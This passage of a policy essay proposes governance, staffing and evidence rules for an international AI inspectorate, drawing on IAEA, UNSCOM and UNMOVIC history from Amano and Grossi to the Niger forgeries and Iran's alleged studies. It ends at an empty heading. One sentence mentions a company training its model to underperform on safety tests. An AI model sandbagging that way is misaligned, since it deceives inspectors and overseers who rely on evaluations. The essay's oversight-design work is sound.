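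It is better evidence of how governments get a sympathetic head without giving instructions. LobeLog's *Cable* notes that Amano also described his role as less political than ElBaradei's and saw the agency mainly as a party to its safeguards agreement with Iran. He may well have believed this, but it also suited the United States after its quarrel with ElBaradei. The Statute forbids the Director General to take instructions from governments, but they can still elect someone who already agrees with them.

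The mention of senior appointments is harder to excuse. Under the Statute, the Director General is responsible for hiring staff, and members must not try to influence how he does it. If Amano privately assured one member about who would get the top posts, the other members had a fair complaint, even if every appointee was excellent.

The leak also let Iran answer any later report from Amano by quoting the words the cable attributed to him, without having to find an error in the report. The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran* pointed out at the time that Tehran could treat the leak as one more reason not to cooperate.

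### Grossi runs for Secretary-General

Amano died in office in 2019. The Board chose Rafael Grossi that autumn through a similar series of ballots and then appointed him by acclamation. If the candidates had deadlocked again, the chair would have called for new nominations within two weeks, and the same candidates could have stood (InDepthNews). Grossi's second term runs until December 2027.

In October 2025 Grossi announced that he would run for UN Secretary-General, and Argentina nominated him the following month. The UN General Assembly had just adopted a resolution under which candidates with posts in the UN system "should consider suspending their work" during the campaign, to avoid conflicts of interest. The presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council repeated this in the letter that opened nominations. Grossi replied that the text obliged him only to consider suspending his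 work, that he had considered it, and that the nature of his job required him to stay. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) printed the exchange.

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who headed the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, faced the same request. She stepped aside temporarily when her nomination became formal in March 2026. PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Assembly's signal "should be taken seriously" and that UNCTAD's team was strong enough to carry on without her. She kept campaigning and planned to meet the Russian foreign minister in Moscow in April, but she was no longer making decisions at UNCTAD that Russia might care about.

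Grossi's defence has some merit. The lawyers Noam Morris and Ashley Stanley-Ryan argue in *Campaigning From Within* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the head of an agency cannot realistically withdraw for months, because the work depends on continuous contact with governments. Grossi was dealing with a war in Iran and with the Russian-controlled Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. Sam Daws, a former UN official, called him "quite a neutral, steady, international civil servant" and noted that the IAEA lies outside the core UN system, although he thought the request probably still applied. Another former official, who spoke to PassBlue anonymously, was less sympathetic, saying that a well-run agency has deputies who can take over.

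The case against staying rests on how the UN fills the job. A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and must avoid a veto from any of the five permanent members. The anonymous official imagined a new danger at Zaporizhzhia that called for blunt criticism of Russia. If Moscow told Grossi to back off, he would know that Russia could end his candidacy. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a researcher in international law, expected him to avoid policies that would anger the United States. Grossi himself linked the two jobs when he announced his bid, saying that what he did at the IAEA spoke "more than words and visions and promises", according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA chief Grossi announces candidacy for UN secretary-general post* (2025). In June 2026, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, he said that a Secretary-General is there to solve problems rather than to act as a judge,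 and that he believed in a practical one more than in one who accuses others. That may be a sensible view of the UN job, but the head of an inspectorate sometimes has to accuse a government, which is awkward while promising a gentler style to the governments that will vote on the next post.

Iran objected on other grounds. Its UN ambassador, Saeid Iravani, told the Security Council that anyone who failed to condemn attacks on safeguarded nuclear facilities was unfit to lead the UN, according to Middle East Online's *Iran rejects Grossi’s UN bid over failure to condemn nuclear strikes*. Grossi rejected the charge of bias and said Iran still had to account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, the Iranian state broadcaster's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective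 outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) reported.

None of these critics has identified an IAEA finding that Grossi changed to win votes. The anonymous official called the worry about Russia speculative. Grossi also called for restraint after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, although silence might have helped him more in Washington. Jean Krasno, who campaigns for a woman Secretary-General and was otherwise critical of Grossi, acknowledged his call for restraint.

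The voting does not suggest that his conduct had won him Western support either. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged Grossi and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged him (ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026)). Only two of those three could have been Russia and China, so at least one was the United States, Britain or France. He may still have tried to please Western governments and failed.

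By 4 December Grossi had little chance, but nobody else had won. Grynspan led with 11 votes to 4, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 votes to 5, with one permanent member against her. António Guterres was due to leave on 31 December, and Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter does not provide for a failure to agree on a successor. The Straits Times reported in *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) that officials were drafting contingency plans that included an acting chief or an extension for Guterres.

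If Grossi loses, he will spend another year inspecting on behalf of governments that have just turned him down. The same situation would be more serious at an AI inspectorate, because its head would mostly inspect the United States and China, which can both veto a candidate for Secretary-General.

### Leadership rules for an AI inspectorate

A non-renewable term of about seven years would remove the pressure that ElBaradei faced in 2005. The inspectorate's members would lose the chance to drop a poor head after four years, but IAEA members have hardly used it. More seriously, a long term would protect a biased head as well as an independent one. Amano gave his reported assurances before he took office, and a guaranteed seven years would not have discouraged them.

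The members would also need a way to dismiss a head for misconduct, and governments can abuse that too. In 2002, OPCW members removed the organization's first head, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part supported the dismissal. Abstentions are useful in an appointment because they let an opponent give way without endorsing the winner, as happened in 2009, but they should not make it easier to fire someone. An AI inspectorate could allow dismissal only after an independent panel has found misconduct and two-thirds of all members have voted for it.

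Barring the inspectorate's head from seeking other international office would directly address Grossi's situation. The simplest version would treat accepting a nomination as resigning. The bar should last for a few years after the head leaves, or heads will seek support privately while still in office, and it should also cover jobs at AI companies. Some good people would then refuse the post, and a generous pension would only partly make up for that. The UN would lose little, since Kofi Annan is the only serving UN official it has ever chosen as Secretary-General. Temporary leave, which Grynspan took, is a weaker remedy because a candidate who loses returns to working with the governments that voted.

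Requiring a candidate to win separate majorities among US allies, China's partners and everyone else is the most obvious way to prevent a repeat of 2009 with the United States and China on opposite sides. This rule would have two problems. First, somebody would have to decide which bloc each state belongs to. IAEA members have not managed to agree on the list of geographical areas that they need in order to enlarge the Board, and a list of geopolitical loyalties would be far more contentious. India would probably refuse to be on it. Second, a small bloc built around one great power would tend to vote as that power wished, so that power would in effect have a veto.

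The race for UN Secretary-General shows how vetoes can stall the choice of a leader. After the ninth straw poll, on 20 November, all eight candidates reportedly faced opposition from at least two permanent members (Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026)). A similar deadlock could leave an AI inspectorate without a head for months, which would benefit any state that was hiding something from inspectors.

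Commercial arbitrators sometimes avoid this problem by letting each party strike names from a list, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. The other members would nominate five candidates, the United States and China would each strike up to two, and the board would choose among the rest by simple majority. At least one candidate would always remain, so neither power could prevent an appointment. To stop a majority from filling the whole list, each member could vote for only one candidate, with the five most popular making the list. Any group with more than a sixth of the votes could then be sure of placing a candidate. The method would still somewhat favour the larger camp, because if it places three candidates, its rival can strike only two. If the process runs late, a deputy from neither power should take over automatically.

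Published hearings would cost little and could not cause deadlock. For the 2026 race, the UN published each candidate's vision statement, curriculum vitae and campaign finances, and held webcast question sessions (United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*). But the permanent members still decide in secret, and the financial disclosures are thin. Grossi's is a single sentence in which he says he will pay for the campaign himself, and candidates do not have to update theirs after nomination. An AI inspectorate should require more, including a running record of campaign money and of meetings with governments and AI companies. Candidates should also have to publish any promise they make about appointments. This would not stop a private conversation like Amano's, but an unpublished promise would be a breach of the rules if it came out. The vote should stay secret,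 because small states may otherwise be afraid to vote against large ones.

Collective leadership would probably work badly, even though it looks fair. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, Soviet and neutral states, but other governments rejected the idea. If an American, a Chinese and a third co-director had to agree on every inspection, the deadlock would move from the election into daily work. If two of the three could decide, the third co-director would have the deciding vote on almost everything that mattered, and both powers would concentrate their pressure on that person. Members would also find it harder to hold three co-directors accountable for a bad inspection than a single head.

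The better arrangement is therefore a single head who is chosen through public hearings and a strike list, serves one term of about seven years, and cannot move to another international post or an AI company afterwards. The strongest objection is that the United States and China, although rivals, would have the most to hide from inspectors, so each might strike the most exacting candidates and leave someone neither fears. The other members can reduce this risk by nominating only people they would be content to see win. They cannot remove it, but an inspectorate whose head was imposed on either power might not get into that country's data centres at all.

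## Who inspects: seconded staff at UNSCOM and recruitment at the IAEA

However carefully members choose an inspectorate's head, its staff carry out the inspections. Inspectors decide what to look at and how far to believe their hosts, and technicians install cameras and handle data. The best-documented case of a government reportedly exploiting those jobs comes from Iraq in the 1990s, where a UN commission worked with experts lent by governments.

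### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

The Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and could staff its Iraq team largely with its own employees. UNSCOM started with no staff and no approved budget, so it asked governments for people. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for the commission, told a United Nations oral history project that governments provided the professional staff and that UN funds paid only for support staff.

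UNSCOM could start quickly because it used seconded staff, who work for an international body while their own government or employer pays them. It had a team in Iraq within two months. UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, wrote in its review *Observations and Lessons Learned* that many countries sent their very best experts in the early years. By December 1998, UNSCOM and the IAEA had carried out almost 300 inspections at more than 1,000 facilities, according to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Squassoni 2003).

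Secondment also had drawbacks unrelated to spying. Governments sent less experienced people as the years passed. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspector back for a follow-up visit, and newcomers spent much of their time learning what their predecessors already knew. Jonathan Tucker, an American who inspected Iraqi biological sites in 1995, recalled in the Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* that his colleagues tended to take their own country's approach, with the French and Russians giving Iraq the benefit of the doubt and the Americans and British being much more sceptical.

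### What the technicians installed

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. At UNSCOM's request, the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio traffic. It gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest was valuable because the same Iraqi services guarded both the weapons and the regime. US officials conceded to Time that the recordings could help to track Saddam's security team and pick bombing targets, although one official said the recordings had helped "only moderately".

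A Washington Post report on 2 March was worse for UNSCOM. In 1996 the commission had acquired equipment to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters, and American technicians installed and ran it. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Post reported that these technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. This operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The Post also reported that at least two more technicians on loan from the US government worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* The Post relied on unnamed officials, and the White House would not comment directly on the hidden antennas.

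The inspections had ended before the revelations. Iraq stopped them in August 1998, and UNSCOM left the country in December, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had complained about spies for years while hiding weapons programmes, and in October 1997 it had demanded that UNSCOM withdraw its American staff. The complaint had been a convenient excuse, but the reports showed that it was fair and made it very hard to send UNSCOM back. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and the Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999.

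### What UNMOVIC changed

By then, a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had made recommendations for a new body. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (1999) called for "a clear United Nations identity", more staff on the UN's own payroll and limits on the use of experts whom governments lend for free.

The new body was the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), chaired by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Under the United Nations (2000) plan, UNMOVIC's staff became UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The chairman had to approve every cost-free expert personally. Governments could pass intelligence to a single office and would get none in return. UNMOVIC also gave every inspector several weeks of training, whereas UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days and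 everyone else none.

UNMOVIC did not have to tell governments which of their citizens it hired. Hansard (2002) records a British minister telling a member of Parliament that seven Britons worked there full-time, "as far as we are aware".

By November 2002 UNMOVIC had about 270 inspectors from more than 40 countries. The inspectors included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002). The Arab League still complained that only two or three were Arabs. Blix told Iraq's foreign minister that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated".

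The contracts did not completely break inspectors' ties to governments. Governments had provided about half of the inspectors, although the UN paid all of them. Squassoni reported that some Americans took leave from government jobs to work for UNMOVIC and kept their benefits. An inspector who expects to return soon to a government job has much the same reasons to please that government as a secondee does. UNMOVIC also continued to accept a few specialists from governments in fields such as medicine and communications, even though the hidden antennas had been in communications equipment.

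### The cost in expertise

About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and UNMOVIC took on only some of the experienced people who remained. When inspections resumed in November 2002, 75% of UNMOVIC's inspectors had never worked in Iraq. Tim McCarthy, who had taken part in 15 UNSCOM inspections, told the Christian Science Monitor that he needed five or six visits before he began to grasp the scale of the weapons programmes.

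Critics of the new rules argued that the best specialists would not give up seniority and benefits for a short UN job. An assessment quoted in the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* partly supports this view, linking the inspectors' short contracts to "a consequent loss of expertise".

UNMOVIC still did well. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons before the invasion of March 2003, and the American team that searched afterwards found none either. Robert Kelley, a senior member of the IAEA's team in Iraq, wrote in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the UN inspectors had been "almost perfectly right". He also disputed that they were novices, writing that a very large fraction of them came from the US military and nuclear weapons laboratories and that most had inspected Iraq before. He was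 probably thinking mainly of the nuclear team, in which case UNMOVIC's own inspectors could still have been novices.

However, Iraq in 2002 was a poor test of whether expertise matters. There was no stockpile to find, so an inspector who missed subtle clues would have reached the same conclusion as one who caught them. UNSCOM's job was harder because Iraq was concealing a biological weapons programme in the early 1990s. UNSCOM's borrowed specialists gathered enough evidence to press Iraq into admitting parts of the programme. An AI inspectorate should plan for a host that is concealing something, as Iraq was then.

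### How the IAEA recruits

The IAEA has never depended on lent staff as heavily as UNSCOM did. Its Statute makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. After that, the agency must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting as widely as possible geographically. The Statute bars staff from taking instructions from governments. It also requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, so most professionals work on fixed-term contracts.

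Contributions and geography pull in opposite directions. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) gives ammunition to both sides. It covers the 1,136 professional and senior staff whom the agency paid from its regular budget in June 2025:

| Area | Share of professional staff |
|---|---|
| Western Europe | 33.1% |
| Eastern Europe | 17.3% |
| Africa | 11.5% |
| North America | 11.0% |
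| Far East | 8.0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.7% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7.2% |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 4.3% |

Developing states make up 68% of the members (122 of 180), but their citizens hold 34.9% of these posts and 32.7% of the senior ones. Seventy-two members have nobody on the list, and Austria, which hosts the agency, has 62. In September 2025 the General Conference again asked for more staff from developing states, particularly in senior and policy-making posts, according to *Philippines Helps Steer Global Consensus for Empowerment of Women and Developing Countries*.

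The big contributors also have grounds to complain. The United States has 98 people, or 8.6% of the staff, and China has 39, or 3.4%. The agency calculates that the Far East has 52 fewer staff than its contributions would justify, and North America has 31 fewer.

These totals are a poor guide to who runs the agency. In June 2025 its six Deputy Directors General came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Italy and Morocco. Four of the six were citizens of permanent members of the Security Council. China had fewer professional staff than Austria but still held one of these six posts, the most powerful below Grossi's.

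The table excludes lent staff. The published report mentions cost-free experts but does not give their number, though members can look up general information about them on a restricted website. Several members also run national support programmes that develop safeguards equipment, train inspectors and lend specialists. Sixteen governments, including those of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, have agreements to fund junior professional officers, and together they paid for 57 over two years.

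The IAEA keeps a core of international civil servants and supplements it with people whom governments pay. This is a reasonable compromise for an agency with 199 vacant posts, some of them empty because it is short of money. But after UNSCOM, a suspicious host would first want to know how many lent experts work on safeguards and which governments sent them, and the staffing report doesn't include either.

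### Posts without influence

A former IAEA expert argues in Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* that senior posts for developing states achieve less than they seem to. The writer found directors from poorer countries in the agency's policy discussions, but many of those countries had few nuclear scientists and weak institutions at home. The essay makes the same complaint about the UN's new scientific panel on AI, where more than two-thirds of the 40 members come from the rich North or hold a second nationality there.

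The essay does not name a decision on which such a director was powerless. The state of science in a member country matters a good deal to its government, even though IAEA officials are not supposed to represent their countries. A foreign ministry with no specialists cannot check an inspection report itself, so when its country sits on the Board, it has to vote on somebody else's reading. The agency's recruitment figures suggest that the shortage of specialists is real, since about 90% of all applications from developing members came from 44 of them. Reserving more posts would add nationalities at headquarters but leave those ministries as dependent as before.

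### Refusing an inspector

Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes inspectors for each state, and the state may reject any of them, either when they are proposed or years later. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

UNSCOM's history shows why states want the right to reject individual inspectors. But a state can also use this right to remove the most knowledgeable inspectors or to punish their governments. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors after Western states had criticised it at the IAEA Board. Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's core team for Iran. Iran was within its formal rights, but the agency lost people who understood Iran's enrichment plants.

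### Staffing an AI inspectorate

UNMOVIC found that people with hands-on experience of making chemical and biological weapons were scarce and came from very few states. Expertise in frontier AI is similarly concentrated, and the companies that have it pay far more than the UN does, often partly in shares. Most qualified recruits might therefore favour a former employer or try to impress a future one, perhaps by sharing a rival's trade secrets.

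Pay is the more manageable problem. If the inspectorate hired 100 specialists to test models and paid each of them €500,000 a year above the UN scale, the extra cost would be €50 million a year, or about 11% of a budget the size of the IAEA's regular one. Finance ministries and staff on the normal scale would hate this, but it is affordable. Most of the staff would not need such salaries. Nikita Smidovich, who ran UNMOVIC's training, said inspectors only had to be able "to spot deviations from the norm", and that is probably true of someone counting chips or reading power meters. It is harder to work out whether a company has trained its model to underperform on a safety test.

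UNMOVIC reported that Iraq could not accuse every team of a hidden agenda when the inspectors came from so many countries. Mixed teams also make trusting and sceptical inspectors work together, which would have helped with the habits Tucker described. In AI, however, the United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying when they worked abroad and of leniency when they inspected sites in their own country. The two rivals could supply equal teams, as Argentina and Brazil do. Alternatively, an international inspectorate could draw the leader and most members of each team from third countries. American and Chinese specialists would help design the tests but would not enter each other's sites.

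**Training institutes.** That plan needs many more third-country inspectors than exist today. Regional institutes in developing states could train them, along with the officials at home who will have to read the inspectorate's reports. This would answer the complaint in Envoy better than a quota of senior posts. Companies would try to hire the best graduates, so the inspectorate should offer free training only to people who commit to a few years on its roster. Rosters are cheap to maintain: after the Iraq war, UNMOVIC kept 383 trained experts on call, only 33 of them on its New York staff, with a total budget of about $12 million a year, according to the Arms Control Association. People on a roster have other jobs, so the inspectorate should exclude anyone who currently works for an AI developer.

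**Cooling-off periods.** AI methods go out of date so quickly that a long wait between leaving a company and joining the inspectorate would waste the knowledge that made the recruit worth hiring. The inspectorate would do better to hire people at once and bar them from inspecting their old employer for several years. A wait makes more sense when inspectors leave. The inspectorate could pay them for a year during which they may not work for any company they have inspected.

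Copying the IAEA's fixed-term contracts would be a mistake for an AI inspectorate. A nuclear inspector whose contract ends can often return to a national laboratory or regulator, but an AI inspector would mostly have to look for work at the companies under inspection, and would know this from the first day. The core staff should therefore have long careers, even though some will fall behind technically. The roster can supply people with more current knowledge.

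Inspectors should own no shares in AI companies or their main suppliers. Recruits would have to sell any they own before starting, and those with private-company shares they cannot sell should not inspect at all. Broad index funds should be exempt because almost every pension now contains some AI stock. The IAEA has already tightened the conflict-of-interest terms for its 280 consultants, which cover commercial advantage among other things. A share ban is easy to enforce, but it doesn't address loyalty to a country.

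**Limits on secondment.** A rule that barred seconded staff from inspections but let them provide technical support would have admitted the technicians who reportedly did the spying in Iraq. Nobody paid by another employer should install or maintain equipment at an inspected site, or have access to the inspectorate's own network. Secondees could still teach at the institutes or research monitoring methods, provided that the inspectorate publishes their names and who pays them. Anyone on leave from a government or company with a guaranteed job to return to should count as seconded.

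Hosts would also need some right to refuse inspectors. Each state might reject up to a tenth of the list every year without giving reasons, and an independent panel would have to approve any further rejections. Inspections would still go ahead as scheduled with the remaining inspectors.

These rules would deprive the inspectorate of expertise when it can least do without it. In the first few years, many of the best model testers would be American or Chinese, and some would join only if they could return to their old jobs. If the inspectorate turned them away, it might be independent and still miss what a company was hiding. UNMOVIC had almost three years to recruit and train before its first inspection, but an AI agreement reached in a hurry might allow only months. The treaty could therefore let people on leave from other jobs test models for the first three years, under a team leader from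 a third country and with a record of every command they run. The treaty itself should set the end date, because governments that like having their own people inside will otherwise find reasons to extend the exception.

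## What counts as evidence: foreign intelligence in the Iraq and Iran files

Inspectors loyal to no government can still reach a wrong conclusion if a government gives them false evidence. Under intense public scrutiny, the IAEA has twice had to judge documents that incriminated a state and came from its adversaries. In 2003 it showed that papers about an Iraqi purchase of uranium were forgeries. Later it judged a much larger collection of papers on Iran credible overall, though Iran insisted they were fabricated.

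### Three streams of information

The IAEA uses three kinds of information about each state. The first is the state's own declarations and reports. The second is what the agency gathers itself, through means such as inspections, samples and camera recordings. The third is everything else, including scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and state-supplied intelligence, meaning information that one government gives the inspectorate about another state.

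According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), states send the agency about 700,000 accounting entries a year, and third-party information, which includes intelligence, is "a very small part" of what it has. But declarations cover only what a state chooses to declare, so a single tip may be the only sign of a hidden plant.

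Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on checking that declared material was where states said it was. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was much more advanced than the United States or the IAEA had suspected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. In 1991 the secretariat set up a unit to analyse open sources. It also told the Board that it would use information that members had collected "through national means", which usually means spies and spy satellites.

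In 2014 the IAEA described how it handles foreign intelligence. Experts on its staff assess each item and compare it with everything else the agency knows about the state. If the item still raises a concern, the agency first asks the state about it. The agency said it had found some intelligence accurate and some "lacking in credibility", but it gave no figures and named no suppliers. Members therefore cannot check whether most tips about a country come from that country's main rival, even if they suspect it.

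### The Niger letters

In January 2003 President George W. Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Much of the case rested on about a dozen pages of letters and other papers that seemed to record a sale by Niger. An Italian journalist had given copies to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, according to a declassified chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The journalist's source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the deal within days, and on 12 and 13 January it warned the CIA that the papers might be forgeries. A CIA officer noticed only then that the CIA had no copy.

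Jacques Baute, the French scientist who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the United States for details on 6 January. The Americans began handing over the documents on 4 February, warning that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. Baute was travelling constantly, but he recalled in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from an American government laboratory, that once he could sit down with the papers for a couple of hours, "it was obvious that these documents were wrong". One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* reports that another had a plainly fake signature of Niger's president, and that a senior IAEA official said anyone using Google could have spotted the errors in its text.

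Over the next few weeks, the agency obtained genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their form, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. Iraq and Niger both denied the sale, and outside experts agreed with the agency's analysis, as Director General Mohamed ElBaradei explained in CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003). Inspectors also questioned the former Iraqi ambassador whose trip to Niger had featured in the affair. He told Time that they wanted to know who had kept the embassy's seal.

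Baute gave the Americans his analysis on 3 March, and ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". The CIA wrote four days later in *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) that it did not dispute his conclusion. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement, as the former Reuters reporter Louis Charbonneau recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023).

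Baute recognised the forgery within hours, and the agency proved it within four weeks. The United States had held the documents for almost four months before the agency received them. If the agency had received them in October, its finding would have come before Bush's speech, although there is little reason to think it would have prevented the war.

The CIA's chronology also shows two problems that are harder to spot than a wrong name. First, the CIA received the documents in translation, without the mistakes in format and grammar that exposed the originals as forgeries. Second, several governments seemed to confirm each other's suspicions. In November 2002 a French official told the Americans that France also had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, but Baute later explained that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents.

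Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a hidden site exists, and a tip is four times as likely to arrive if the site exists as if it doesn't. The tip raises the chance to about 31%. A second tip of equal quality from an independent source raises it to 64%, but a second tip based on the same document as the first leaves it at 31%. Inspectors therefore need to count original sources rather than the governments that pass on the tips, but intelligence services want to hide their sources most of all.

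Baute blamed the failure on analysts who shape their work to please the level above them. In Washington at the time, that meant finding proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. An inspectorate faces the same risk, because its staff also have superiors with expectations. Baute's remedy was to have competent people argue against every important item and always consider that it might be false.

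The Niger case was easy in some respects. The forgeries were crude, Baute's team had known Iraq's nuclear programme for years, and inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. The agency had none of these advantages with Iran.

### The alleged studies

In 2005 the IAEA learned of more than a thousand pages of documents about Iran, which it later called the "alleged studies". They described work on a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's re-entry vehicle to carry a new payload. The IAEA (2011) attributed them only to "a Member State". According to Common Dreams (2008), US intelligence had acquired them in 2004 from an unknown source, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop.

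Iran never had a proper chance to examine the documents. The agency shared some of the material between February and May 2008, and Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as forgeries, mainly because of faults in the documents' form and format. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, said that the agency had received much of the material only electronically and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran kept asking for originals, or at least copies. In another statement to the Board, ElBaradei publicly called on the suppliers to agree.

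The restriction hurt the agency as well as Iran. A digital copy has no paper or ink to test, so the agency had to ask the supplying state about its own forensic checks. The restriction also weakened the agency's complaint that Iran's answers were vague. Some were vague or contradictory, and Iran stopped engaging on the subject in August 2008, but it could reasonably say that it had not seen the full evidence.

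The agency looked for support elsewhere, and by 2011 it had received information from more than ten other states, including procurement and financial records. It had also studied satellite images and interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. A foreign weapons expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, which the agency confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself. The IAEA concluded that the information was "overall, credible". However, different governments may rely on the same source, as the French had shown over Niger, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these reports were independent.

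### What the agency concluded in 2015

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) is more useful than the 2011 report because it goes through twelve areas one by one. The evidence was uneven:

| Subject | What the agency could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops for missile parts | Visits to two, videos of all three | They matched the documents |
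| Building at the Parchin military site | Swipe samples and satellite images | They did not support Iran's account of the building |
| Green salt | A visit to the mine said to be a possible source of the uranium | Process design was flawed and of low quality; no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle |
| Computer models of a nuclear device | Iranian publications and a doctoral thesis | Iran had done such modelling, but it was incomplete and fragmented |
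| Preparing a test; arming and firing a warhead | No new information since 2011 | No separate conclusion |

The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some uncoordinated activities continued afterwards. According to The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and there were no credible indications of it after 2009. In 2011 the agency had written that some activities might still be going on.

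Critics question whether the Iran documents are authentic. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) objected that the agency seemed untroubled by missing security markings and seals, although it had rejected the Niger papers partly because of their form. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) suggests that Israel may have forged a later paper on high explosives, partly because the paper supported Israel's case against a 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. A motive does not prove forgery, but the same article also reports that a document obtained in 2008 had reinforced the trust that Olli Heinonen, then a senior IAEA official, placed in the earlier papers. If that document was intelligence too, he was using one unverified item to support another.

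The agency's defenders can point out that it corrected itself, sometimes in Iran's favour. In 2014 it re-examined a suspected gap of several kilograms in Iran's uranium accounts and accepted that the gap was within the margin of measurement error. By mid-2015 it had also downgraded an indicator about neutron sources. In the final report it acknowledged that civilian industry increasingly used the type of detonator that had worried the agency. Its conclusion that coordinated work had ended in 2003 was also close to the American estimate that Israel wanted to discredit.

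The overall finding for the years before 2004 seems well supported, since Iran confirmed much of the information about the organisations involved. The case for each individual document is weaker. The appearance of real workshops in a document is limited evidence that it is authentic, because a capable forger would include them. The agency also found textual matches between Iranian publications and the modelling studies that members had supplied, but these could mean either that the same scientists wrote both or that somebody copied from the publications. Corroboration is stronger when it tests the incriminating claim itself, as when samples from Parchin were used to test Iran's explanation of the building. The samples did not prove that Iran had tested explosives there, and Iran's extensive building work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to find out.

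In January 2016 Iran sent its own assessment of the report, and the IAEA distributed a summary to all members as *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016). An AI inspectorate should do the same, and ideally publish the reply with the report.

### The archive

In 2018, Israeli agents took a large collection of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on television. The IAEA (2018) responded on 1 May by restating its 2015 findings. In September, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asked Iran a single question or demanded to inspect a single new site, according to Russia in Global Affairs. Director General Yukiya Amano replied that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when needed.

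Netanyahu had named another warehouse in Tehran in that speech. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Amano's caution had caused a delay of some months, but the agency now had its own evidence. Iran could no longer respond just by calling the archive a fake, because it had to explain the particles.

### Five steps for handling intelligence

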